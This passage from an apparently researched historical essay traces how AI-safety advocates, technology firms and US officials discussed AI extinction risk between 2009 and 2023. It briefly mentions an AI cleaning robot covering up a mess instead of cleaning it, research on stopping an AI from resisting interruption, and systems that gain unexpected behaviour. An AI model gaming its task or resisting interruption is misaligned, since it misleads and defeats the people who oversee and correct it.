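Bostrom described another hazard that fits the worry about respectability. Some topics attract crackpots, so a serious academic who works on one may look like a crackpot too. The ablest people then avoid the topic, or make their work excessively formal because cranks find formality hard to imitate. He considered this a loss to society as well as to the individuals.

The 2009 panel's verdict and the insults that followed show that the danger to reputations was real. A young computer scientist who needed a job had good reason to describe his work as "robustness" and not mention extinction. But silence made the problem worse, because when most of the worried people say nothing, the few who speak look eccentric and the others become even less willing to join them.

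More AI researchers may also have shared their concern than they realised. Machine-learning researchers hadn't ruled out extinction in the 2016 survey, and by 2022, according to Grace, their median estimate of its probability was between 5 and 10 per cent. People were still telling her that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors that there was a problem.

Fear of partisanship had less evidence behind it. The blogger of 2017 heard that public outreach could polarise the issue, and replied that friendly outreach needn't do so, though confrontation might. A split developed while the community was still fairly quiet. A former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute recalled in the 2023 LessWrong discussion that by about 2019, outspoken researchers of AI's present harms and of its future dangers were dismissing each other's concerns. He expected a public fight once AI worries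 became mainstream. He suggested that people from each side attend the other's conferences and write papers in the other's language, but nobody had time to organise this.

Keeping a low profile didn't keep effective altruists out of politics or make them popular with politicians. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark repeated by Transformer, that Silicon Valley sees them as just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they're "the devil". A loud campaign might have been even more divisive.

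### Friends in the companies, and fear of losing a race

The correspondents of 2017 also worried that regulation would restrict ethical developers and leave AI to bad actors. Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in the community, later set out a similar case. If safety advocates slowed anyone down, it would probably be the most careful American companies. On this view, campaigning against the companies' work would also betray their researchers, who were friends of the safety community and whose friendship helped safety advocates to be heard inside the laboratories.

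Grace examines the race argument with a simple game. Two players each own ten units, and building AI costs one. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other owns. Under these rules, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 per cent chance that building, by one player or both, destroys everything they own. A player who builds alone now expects to lose one unit, because the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the cost of building. The other player loses ten whether or not the destruction happens. If both build, each expects to lose six, and if neither builds, they lose nothing.

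The best move is therefore to copy the other player. Someone whose rival is building should build too, but if both are confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to start. With these payoffs, building is always the better move when the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and never the better move when it is above 90 per cent. Grace says the numbers are made up. If extinction is treated as much worse than losing the race, the 45 per cent threshold falls a long way. The game doesn't settle whether the United States should slow down, but it does show that "someone worse will build it anyway" isn't an adequate answer without an estimate of how likely extinction is. People who expected extinction had the least reason to find that argument convincing.

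She is also impatient with the idea that asking for caution betrays a friend. She argues that researchers don't want to destroy the world, that many of them share the fear, and that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She thinks that if safety people were afraid the laboratories would punish them, they should have said so instead of calling it loyalty. Steven Byrnes, whom she quotes, had a similar fear. He expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

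The friendships may have been worth protecting. One commenter in the 2023 LessWrong discussion had joined an industry laboratory to advise people making important decisions. He thought this had gone well, but said that outsiders wouldn't see much evidence of it. That could easily be true, though it is also what he would be inclined to think. In a survey of 17 AI safety experts described in Transformer, Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily tell the community's stated motives from a plan to gain power. The respondents' main complaints about their own field were its insularity and overly theoretical arguments.

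Participants in the same LessWrong discussion also mention a financial connection. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder supported research on AI risk, had a large stake in Anthropic. Such a connection gives people a motive to be gentle with a company, but it doesn't prove that anyone kept quiet because of it. Grace also suspects that some people had more personal motives. They may have hoped that a safe superintelligence would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, hated to sound like Luddites, or found the project of building a mind too interesting to oppose.

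### Working quietly with officials

The main alternative to a public campaign was to put knowledgeable people near the officials who would eventually make decisions. By June 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, had published a guide to jobs in AI policy. Wiblin (2017) promoted it in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* with questions such as who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race. He raised these concerns openly, but he was addressing people who might want the jobs.

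That September, Flynn (2017) argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the important questions were still too tangled for much practical policy work. He wanted researchers to untangle them first, while others built careers in influential positions, especially in governments, global institutions and big technology firms. He later marked the post as no longer endorsed. His own career followed a similar route. He was the founding assistant director of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* also lists him as a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had co-chaired the task force that wrote a US strategic plan for AI in 2016.

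A policy worker who had spent about eighteen months in Washington described the result in the 2023 LessWrong discussion. He knew perhaps 10 to 20 people fairly well who worked on AI policy, either full time or mainly because they wanted to improve it, and had met about 100 more. Most had started before 2022 and held ordinary-looking jobs in government or think tanks. He thought this sort of work had helped restrict China's access to AI chips, which he saw as a step towards American regulation of AI. Many officials wanted those restrictions for other reasons, so it's hard to know how much difference these people made.

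An official may work in the next office to someone who understands extinction risk without having heard about it. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI (2024) claims that many people at the more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". MIRI was defending its own blunter approach, so it had a reason to describe them that way. The Washington commenter offers a less damning explanation for some of them. His contacts tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5 and 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent or more on LessWrong. These contacts gave more weight to policies that would be useful even if AI caused no deaths, and they may have been saying what they thought.

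Discretion also drew criticism once outsiders noticed it. In September 2022 a hostile critic wrote in Salon that longtermists, whose movement grew out of effective altruism and gives great weight to the far future, had begun by "infiltrating governments", though he admitted that they didn't describe it that way. "Infiltrating" is a loaded word for taking a job at a think tank, but a movement that trains people for government while telling voters little about its greatest fear invites this kind of criticism. Most of the country had never heard of them. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that "Who are you guys?" is the usual reaction outside Washington and Silicon Valley.

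### Changing course

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center for AI Safety, cut back on technical work and began writing for wider audiences because he expected a surge of interest in AI. Posting as "Dan H" in the 2023 LessWrong discussion, he gave two reasons for this expectation. He had long thought that Google would see language models as a threat to its search engine once they did well enough on a standard set of exam questions, and he had noticed well-connected guests at a rich person's party becoming much more anxious about AI. He finished a paper for lay readers on how natural selection might favour AIs over humans, then held it back for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

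His group also ran a competition for arguments about AI risk. An organiser admitted that nearly all the entries were weak. In mid-2022, LessWrong users objected that the contest looked too much like political advocacy. The organiser thought norms against such advocacy were reasonable for a research forum, but said they had discouraged people from doing the advocacy that many users now wanted.

Grace published her essay that December, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, though she had been arguing about the subject for months. She presented slowing AI as an ordinary thing to do. Countries had held back human cloning and nuclear power, and American regulators had banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She suggested that people who wanted to slow AI could lobby funders, ask laboratories to agree on when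 to pause, write opinion pieces or go on television. She had never had trouble explaining the danger to strangers, including a make-up artist and many Uber drivers, though such conversations are weak evidence of how people vote. She only tentatively favoured trying to slow AI, but she was more confident that people had rejected the idea without thinking it through.

MIRI's change was more dramatic because it started further from public outreach. It moved its priorities towards policy and communications in 2023, and announced the new strategy in January 2024. Its two main reasons were that it had even less hope than before that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and that the public had responded better than expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking participants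 for their probability of doom. MIRI's chief executive, who was there, wrote that the institute wouldn't have predicted this at the beginning of the year.

By May, MIRI's demand was much clearer. It wanted major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous work if they later decided to. People had advised MIRI to protect its credibility by staying within the Overton window, but it replied that it wanted to "shatter" the window. It expected normal political bargaining to weaken any law, so it thought legislators would pass a strong enough one only if they believed that superintelligence would kill their own children. It planned to publish basic explanations for newcomers, including the book that came out in 2025, but left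 protests to others. It also asked insiders who had "largely kept silent" to start talking to friends and family.

A colleague at MIRI called Lisa disagreed. In a footnote to the January announcement, she argued that research was still what the institute did best. She expected solid technical evidence, given to the laboratories and to regulators' scientific advisers, to achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also doubted that there would be substantial regulation within one to three years.

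### Dropped balls and hindsight

The person who started the 2023 LessWrong discussion, a reader of the forum for at least ten years, asked why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, writing accessible material and making political contacts to prepare for the time when the public started to listen. A volunteer organiser agreed that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". He said that it had too few people who did things, and that its thinkers had so little faith in the wider public that they sometimes discouraged those who wanted to try.

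Others defended the old priorities. The former Future of Humanity Institute researcher said that the institute had dozens of projects that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. One of them, a system for testing how to talk to the public about existential risk, stalled for lack of staff. Senior people were busy with work he still considers more valuable, such as Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which he says UN officials later read. Another commenter said that any media plan would have become outdated every couple of years, and that voters cared far more about the economy and health care. A third rejected the premise because he thought the campaign had gone well since ChatGPT, with prominent signatories and sympathetic newspapers. He credited the community's twenty years of groundwork.

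The shortage of people was real, especially in the early years, but it resulted partly from what funders chose to pay for. A small part of what Open Philanthropy eventually spent on alignment research would have paid for a press office. The shortage also doesn't explain why people discouraged the few who wanted to do outreach. Some were still uneasy about outreach in 2023. One commenter called every new member of the community a liability and described a tenth of Americans taking an interest in superintelligence as a nightmare.

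The friendly reception of 2023 came just after ChatGPT, so it doesn't prove the public would have listened in 2016. But MIRI's surprise suggests it hadn't tested its low expectations very thoroughly. The commenter who had joined an industry laboratory had a narrower regret, that the community had no very large demands ready when opinion suddenly shifted. He had assumed it would ask for more as it gradually convinced more people. People could have worked on such demands in private for years without attracting investors, embarrassing anyone or annoying their friends.

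## What did technology companies tell governments and the public before 2023?

In 2009, a group of leading computer scientists proposed telling the public not to worry about AI. They belonged to the sceptical panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). At the time, the people who feared extinction were mostly talking to one another. Over the following decade, several technology companies and their allies gave similar reassurances, promising benefits and treating the danger as remote. Companies that were openly trying to build AGI instead said that AI had to be developed carefully and that they would do so.

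### A plan to reassure people

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that one group of panellists suggested outreach about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". The group wanted to explain why scientists felt comfortable, teach outsiders about AI's promise, and turn outsiders' attention to nearer problems. The panel's examples of such problems included criminals using machine learning to write better computer viruses. Members still agreed that research on checking how complex systems might behave would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help people work out how likely one was.

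They were comfortable because AI was moving slowly. Horvitz and Selman held the main meeting at Asilomar, in California, partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombining DNA. But the biologists had an urgent problem and a moratorium on some of their research, whereas AI scientists openly called their own field's pace somewhat disappointing. The urgency about AI came from non-experts, and Horvitz and Selman cite a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity as examples.

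The panel can hardly be called industry outreach. Horvitz worked for Microsoft, but the 25 members were advising a scientific society, and the only publicity AAAI lists is a conference briefing and a New York Times article. Some members also changed their minds. Selman recalls in *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. He says that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz signed the 2015 open letter, and Thomas Dietterich, another panellist, co-wrote the article that reprinted it. Andrew Ng, also a member, became known for comparing worries about AI turning evil to worries about overpopulation on Mars.

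### Overpopulation on Mars

In early 2015, an interviewer for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* asked Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might live on Mars in a few hundred years and die of pollution there, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He also said he saw no realistic path from the software he was building to AI turning evil.

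He had some evidence for this. Translation systems had been trained on nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much. Ng inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. That was reasonable in 2015, but it was no basis for estimating how long those algorithms would take to find. When the interviewer asked about the next 40 years, Ng didn't answer directly, and elsewhere in the interview he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years.

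The Mars comparison only works if people will have enough time to prepare once the danger is close. Yampolskiy objects that making AI safe might take longer than building it, in which case safety researchers would need the long wait. Ng was also answering a slightly different fear, that software would become sentient or turn evil. Bostrom's paperclip machine needn't be sentient or evil, since it only pursues the goal that somebody gave it.

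Ng was still using the comparison two years later. At a conference in March 2016, he conceded that robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reports that Ng didn't object to people starting committees to study this, but didn't want to be on one. AAAI lists him among the 2009 panellists, so he had already served on such a committee.

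He did worry about unemployment, which he called the worst case in InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015). He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income, or paying people to study if the United States wasn't ready for that. By 2017 he was arguing that hype about evil AI helped to whitewash this more serious problem, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He did more than reassure the public, since he warned that his own industry's products would take people's jobs. But his remedies would have cost Baidu very little, because governments would pay for the retraining and the company could continue its research.

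### Two billionaires and a prize for Luddites

In July 2017, soon after Musk had addressed the US governors, a viewer asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about Musk's remarks during a live video. Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that he didn't understand the "naysayers" and found their scenarios "pretty irresponsible". But he added that people need to be careful about what they build and how it will be used.

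Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg then mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) presents this as a hint that he understood AI well enough. But a computer vision award has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligence. The exchange made the question look like a quarrel between two rich men and can't have helped readers decide who was right.

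The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made a deliberate effort to reach legislators. In December 2015 it published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, for whoever had done most to "smash the engines of innovation", and invited the public to vote. The nominees included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against killer robots, and states that restricted automatic number-plate readers (ITIF, 2015). Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, said it was important for policymakers to recognise the pattern and champion innovation.

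ITIF (2016) announced in January that AI "alarmists" had won its Luddite Award with 27 per cent of the vote. It complained that Musk's talk of "summoning the demon" undid some of the good he did by investing in AI research. *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016) reports that ITIF conceded the two men weren't really Luddites. A year earlier, the main award had gone to state governments that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a blog post whose writer thought the awards were dumb.

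ITIF announced the result within weeks of the point from which Alfour counts his ten years. By then, at least one organisation was already telling policymakers to ignore talk of an AI apocalypse, which partly supports Alfour's idea of a head start. But most of the public reassurance in this period was a reply to famous warnings. The award responded to Musk and Hawking, and Zuckerberg was responding to Musk. InformationWeek noted that Ng's remarks about unemployment coincided with the third warning in a few months from a leading technology figure.

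### The companies that promised to be careful

When Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale, though such a board leaves the company in charge of checking itself. In remarks that Splinter quotes, he called AI potentially "world changing" and said that he and his co-founders had long felt that people must use it responsibly. The founders didn't tell people that AGI was too far away to think about, but these remarks were much milder than Hawking's warning about the end of the human race.

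OpenAI went further, publicly stating that its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2016 Ian Goodfellow, writing for OpenAI, advised the White House that over the very long term, AI systems would have to understand their users' values and act on them. He suggested public funding so that researchers could start early instead of reacting to serious problems afterwards. His advice is in a government file with many other submissions, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes from 14 that touch on the long-term danger.

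Google and its research company X also wrote to the White House. Both praised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere about faults such as a cleaning robot covering up a mess instead of cleaning it up. Andrew Kim of Google argued that engineering research could and should solve such problems. People worried about superintelligence thought well of this kind of work, and Bostrom's institute was collaborating with DeepMind on how to stop an AI from resisting interruption. But the paper describes the problems at the scale of a cleaning robot, and an official who read only the companies' letters could easily have concluded that their engineers had the problem under control.

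Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another think tank, did draw that conclusion. He told the White House that officials should stop talking about superintelligence in alarming terms, and that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". To support this, he cited OpenAI, founded less than a year earlier partly out of fear of superintelligence, as evidence that private companies were already thinking ahead about the subject. He also quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that it was better to speed up safety research than to hold back the technology.

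Yampolskiy draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' interest in safety. He cites industry coalitions such as the Partnership on AI, along with the open letters, as evidence of a consensus. Both men could be right, because a company can sincerely support safety research and still prefer it to regulation.

### What the White House concluded

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy helped run five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked anyone interested for written advice. It received 161 responses. Officials published their conclusions that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

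"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 White House report, describes an intelligence explosion that could leave humans "extinct at worst", in a passage that MIRI reprints in full. It notes that this has long been a theme of science fiction and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. It then concludes that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy".

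One reason they gave was that the "private-sector expert community" and the Council's technology committee agreed that AGI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, the president's science adviser John Holdren and the chief technology officer Megan Smith wrote that AGI was very unlikely within 20 years. The same document also cites a survey in which half of AI researchers thought AGI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That date is only four years after Holdren and Smith's 20-year period ends, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The officials fairly described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain.

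The government cited people in the private sector on how soon to worry, the question that mattered most for policy, even though companies there had a great deal to lose from regulation. It is much harder to show that this changed the government's answer. AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. An interest group for AI researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) thought superintelligence was decades away, if it ever came. Officials would probably have written much the same thing if they had relied on scientific societies.

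They also argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, they said, the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for some research on longer-term capabilities. This is a good argument for research that is useful in either case, and it doesn't depend on any forecast. But it fails for measures that only make sense if the danger is real, such as an international agreement not to build superintelligence. Nobody in the extracts MIRI chose asks for such an agreement.

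### What the worried asked for

Industry respondents disagreed about the dangers of AI. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. But Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", which is stronger language than any in MIRI's extracts from the institutes that worked on extinction risk. Bostrom's institute recommended four research topics, and the Future of Life Institute wanted more money for research. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, told the officials about I. J. Good, who thought a superintelligent machine might affect the economy a million times as much as John Maynard Keynes had, but wasn't sure whether the effect would be good or bad.

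Even MIRI's Nate Soares told the White House, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space", because experts disagreed so much about AI's future and AI research could save many lives. He explained that the worry was about badly specified goals and had little to do with machines rebelling as they do in films. He did want policymakers to encourage designers of AI systems to cooperate and so avoid a race.

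MIRI called the government's conclusions "very promising" and said the recommendations on AGI seemed reasonable. It is difficult to describe 2016 as a defeat for the people who feared extinction, since they took part in the consultation, officials cited a MIRI paper, and the government recommended some of the research they wanted. Companies didn't need to talk MIRI out of seeking regulation, because it hadn't asked for any.

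The warning had also reached President Barack Obama. In an interview with *Wired* that autumn, which MIRI quotes, he answered questions about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and said he had spoken to people like Elon Musk. He thought it somewhat prudent to define benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He also thought that if general intelligence took three to five decades to arrive, future generations would see it coming and work out what to do.

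His officials asked researchers which milestones would show that AGI was getting close, to work out what that notice would look like. Some would look for a single system that could handle a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that did all the housework. Others would look for one method to replace the separate methods then used for different problems. The rest named specific obstacles, above all transfer learning, in which a program applies what it has learned to new problems. Burden later wrote that language models such as GPT-3 were the first to approach "general-purpose" systems, since the same model could summarise, answer questions, add numbers and write essays. Such models arguably met part of each description, and they arrived within a few years rather than decades.

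Newspapers and websites repeated the reassuring part. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the line about little impact on current policy. Mlot's *White House* (2016) had the headline "don't worry about killer robots". Bill Hibbard objected at the time to the officials' comparison of AI with advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he suspects that they knew better and chose the comparison to avoid alarming people. It's more likely that they believed the forecast they had published.

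Under the next president, the White House held its own summit in May 2018 with business leaders, the heads of industrial research laboratories and some academics. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* includes research, the workforce and "regulatory barriers to AI innovation" among its topics. The worry on the list published in 2018 was that rules might slow companies down, though two years earlier the government had discussed whether people might lose control of AI.

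### Was the scepticism political?

In 2018, Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked whether people might use doubts about superintelligence for political ends. *October Newsletter* introduces this analysis and a companion paper on how to counter misinformation about superintelligence. Baum calls scepticism intellectual when the sceptic wants to understand the question better, and politicised when someone expresses it in public to achieve something else, such as avoiding regulation.

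Baum's main precedent is the tobacco industry. From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that the science on smoking and cancer was unsettled, so governments shouldn't act on it. Other industries later used this strategy against evidence about acid rain and global warming. Companies using it only need to create enough doubt to make regulation look premature, not prove that their products are safe. It can work even if a company's own scientists accept the danger. Baum gives the example of ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns questioned it.

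Baum thought superintelligence might suit this strategy even better. The people who understand AI best are often those building it, whereas outside experts could assess the harm from smoking. Doubt is also hard to remove, because nobody can study a superintelligence before it exists, and testing one might be catastrophic. Some of the companies involved, such as Facebook and Google, also run the services through which people get their news.

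Even so, Baum found little sign of a tobacco-style campaign by May 2018. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements and mostly weren't attacking worried researchers personally. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had also been on the 2009 panel, apologised for publishing a quotation that compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Baum thought that doubts voiced by corporate leaders, such as Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, might have the most potential to shape public debate and policy. He admitted that talk of their motives might be conjecture. He also cited a survey of 45 AGI projects, of which only two were dismissive of the risks. Schmidt was doubtful about superintelligence, but the founders of Google's own AI laboratory had signed a letter about AI safety.

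Baum also thought companies could avoid regulation by expressing concern about superintelligence to look responsible, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. This complicates his test, because if both doubt and concern can be political, a company's public statements alone won't reveal its motives. Critics of the warnings make a similar accusation. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" because they draw governments' attention towards hypothetical future systems.

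The evidence from 2009 to 2018 partly fits Baum's idea. ITIF's award and Hagemann's letter were openly political, since both were meant to influence policymakers, but ITIF and Hagemann may have believed everything they said. Nothing in the award, the letter or the White House submissions that MIRI quotes comes close to a tobacco company misleading the public about its own research.

The record better supports the idea that academics played down superintelligence to protect their field, which Baum thought was perhaps the most significant hint of politicised scepticism. AI researchers remembered losing funding after earlier promises went unmet. In 1973 the Lighthill report, a critical review of the field, led the British Science Research Council to cut its support drastically, and later disappointments brought further years of scarce funding. The ACM group told the White House in 2016 that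 exaggerated hopes could end in a backlash against AI research. AAAI wrote that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Yampolskiy reports that after two researchers wrote a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI, senior colleagues contacted them with concerns about how it might affect funding. This does not show that the scientists' doubts were insincere, but they wanted the public to share those doubts partly to protect their funding.

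Yampolskiy is less forgiving than Baum. He thinks any ethics panel would flag a conflict of interest when the people who build AI also judge its dangers, and he compares them to tobacco and oil companies. The conflict is real, but it doesn't prove that any particular forecast was wrong, and the same objection would apply to researchers whose funding depends on the danger being serious.

### People who simply didn't believe it

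Many people with no commercial interest in AI still doubted the forecasts, as Rees did in 2003 and Wooldridge did before the Lords committee. For most of this period, the state of the technology supported their doubts. Programs beat people at individual games and recognised images, but Burden says they generally had to be trained separately for each task. He regards language models as the important exception.

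Selman's change of mind is also a point in the sceptics' favour. He doubted the warnings when AI was progressing slowly and took them more seriously when computer vision began to work, as someone would if his opinion depended on the evidence. In December 2025 his co-chair Horvitz joined Stuart Russell, who has argued for years that AI systems with badly chosen goals are dangerous, on a panel about AGI that features in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The society had once suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, but it now considered AGI worth a public discussion.

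Doubts about how soon AGI would arrive lasted well beyond ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a survey of 475 AI researchers that AAAI reported in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The question concerned methods rather than extinction, and a researcher could doubt current methods and still fear whatever replaced them. But if so many specialists had such doubts in 2025, companies can't have needed to manufacture them in 2016. A lobbyist who wanted to call regulation premature could quote the sincere doubts of independent scientists.

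## How did extinction risk become front-page news in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Six months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The argument had barely changed. Good had described runaway self-improvement almost sixty years earlier, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for nine years.

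Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that it couldn't have held its hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He was probably right that chatbots had made the hearing possible. But a chatbot that does homework doesn't by itself suggest extinction, so someone still had to argue that AI posed that risk.

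### A letter and a magazine article

The Future of Life Institute had asked for research in 2015. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, instead called on every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, released that month. If the laboratories didn't quickly agree to a pause that outsiders could verify, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm.

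The signatories quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter doesn't contain the word "extinction". It comes closest in a question about building "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which follows questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The drafters seem to have wanted a wide coalition. Their reference list opens with a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models, although Gebru regards the extinction debate as a diversion.

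Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, and named Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first. The signatories included Connor Leahy, chief executive of Conjecture, the start-up that Alfour co-founded. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Musk had been giving similar warnings since 2014, so Bengio's signature was more informative, but Musk was much more famous.

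No government imposed the moratorium, and Yudkowsky thought a moratorium of that kind was too weak. He wrote in *TIME* that same month, under a headline that began "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough", that "if we go ahead on this everyone will die". He asked governments to shut the work down worldwide, by military force if necessary. The part about force alarmed some people who shared his fears. He had made his case on specialist blogs for two decades, but this article soon came up at a White House press briefing.

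### Hinton leaves Google

By May, warning about AI had become "a popular pastime", according to the Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's dangers* (2023). Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger had both joined in. The agency noted that people paid particular attention to warnings from insiders.

On 1 May 2023, Metz reported in the New York Times that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google and that a part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton was one of the most established insiders in AI. He had worked on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, since 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two students built one that learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and Google later bought their company for $44 million. One of those students, Ilya Sutskever, became chief scientist at OpenAI.

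Hinton told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind in 2022, when Google and OpenAI were training systems on far more data than before and he began to suspect that what went on inside them might be better in some ways than what goes on in a brain. He listed false photos, videos and text as his immediate concern and unemployment as a later one. He put the threat to humanity last, and said it would come from systems that pick up unexpected behaviour and are allowed to run code they have written.

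He thought companies should not build larger systems until they understood whether they could control them, and that the race between them would not stop without global regulation. But he doubted such regulation was possible, because nobody could tell whether a company or country was working on AI in secret. He had no plan to offer governments, and he thought the best hope was for scientists to collaborate on ways to control AI.

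Geoffrey Hinton hadn't signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticise Google or its competitors while he was an employee. He also didn't resign to attack the company. On the day the article appeared, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without having to consider how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). The correction made him less of a whistleblower, but it arguably made his warnings more credible because it showed he had no complaint against his old employer.

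Metz also mentions a second open letter, released several days after the first, in which nineteen current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence warned about AI's risks. One of them was Horvitz, who fourteen years earlier had co-chaired the association's panel that doubted there would be any large-scale loss of control. But according to Metz, many of Hinton's own students and colleagues still called the threat hypothetical.

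### A senator's biggest nightmare

Two weeks later, on 16 May, Altman testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT.

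Blumenthal then read Altman's own statement back to him, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," which he called his own biggest nightmare. Altman replied optimistically about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that unemployment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't told the senators what was. Asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

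This is some of the best evidence for Alfour's view that politicians lacked groundwork. A well-briefed senator read a sentence about the end of humanity and thought it was about jobs. It also shows how little an audience learns when a speaker won't repeat what he has said elsewhere. Altman could have explained the sentence to the people best placed to act on it, but he let the subject drop.

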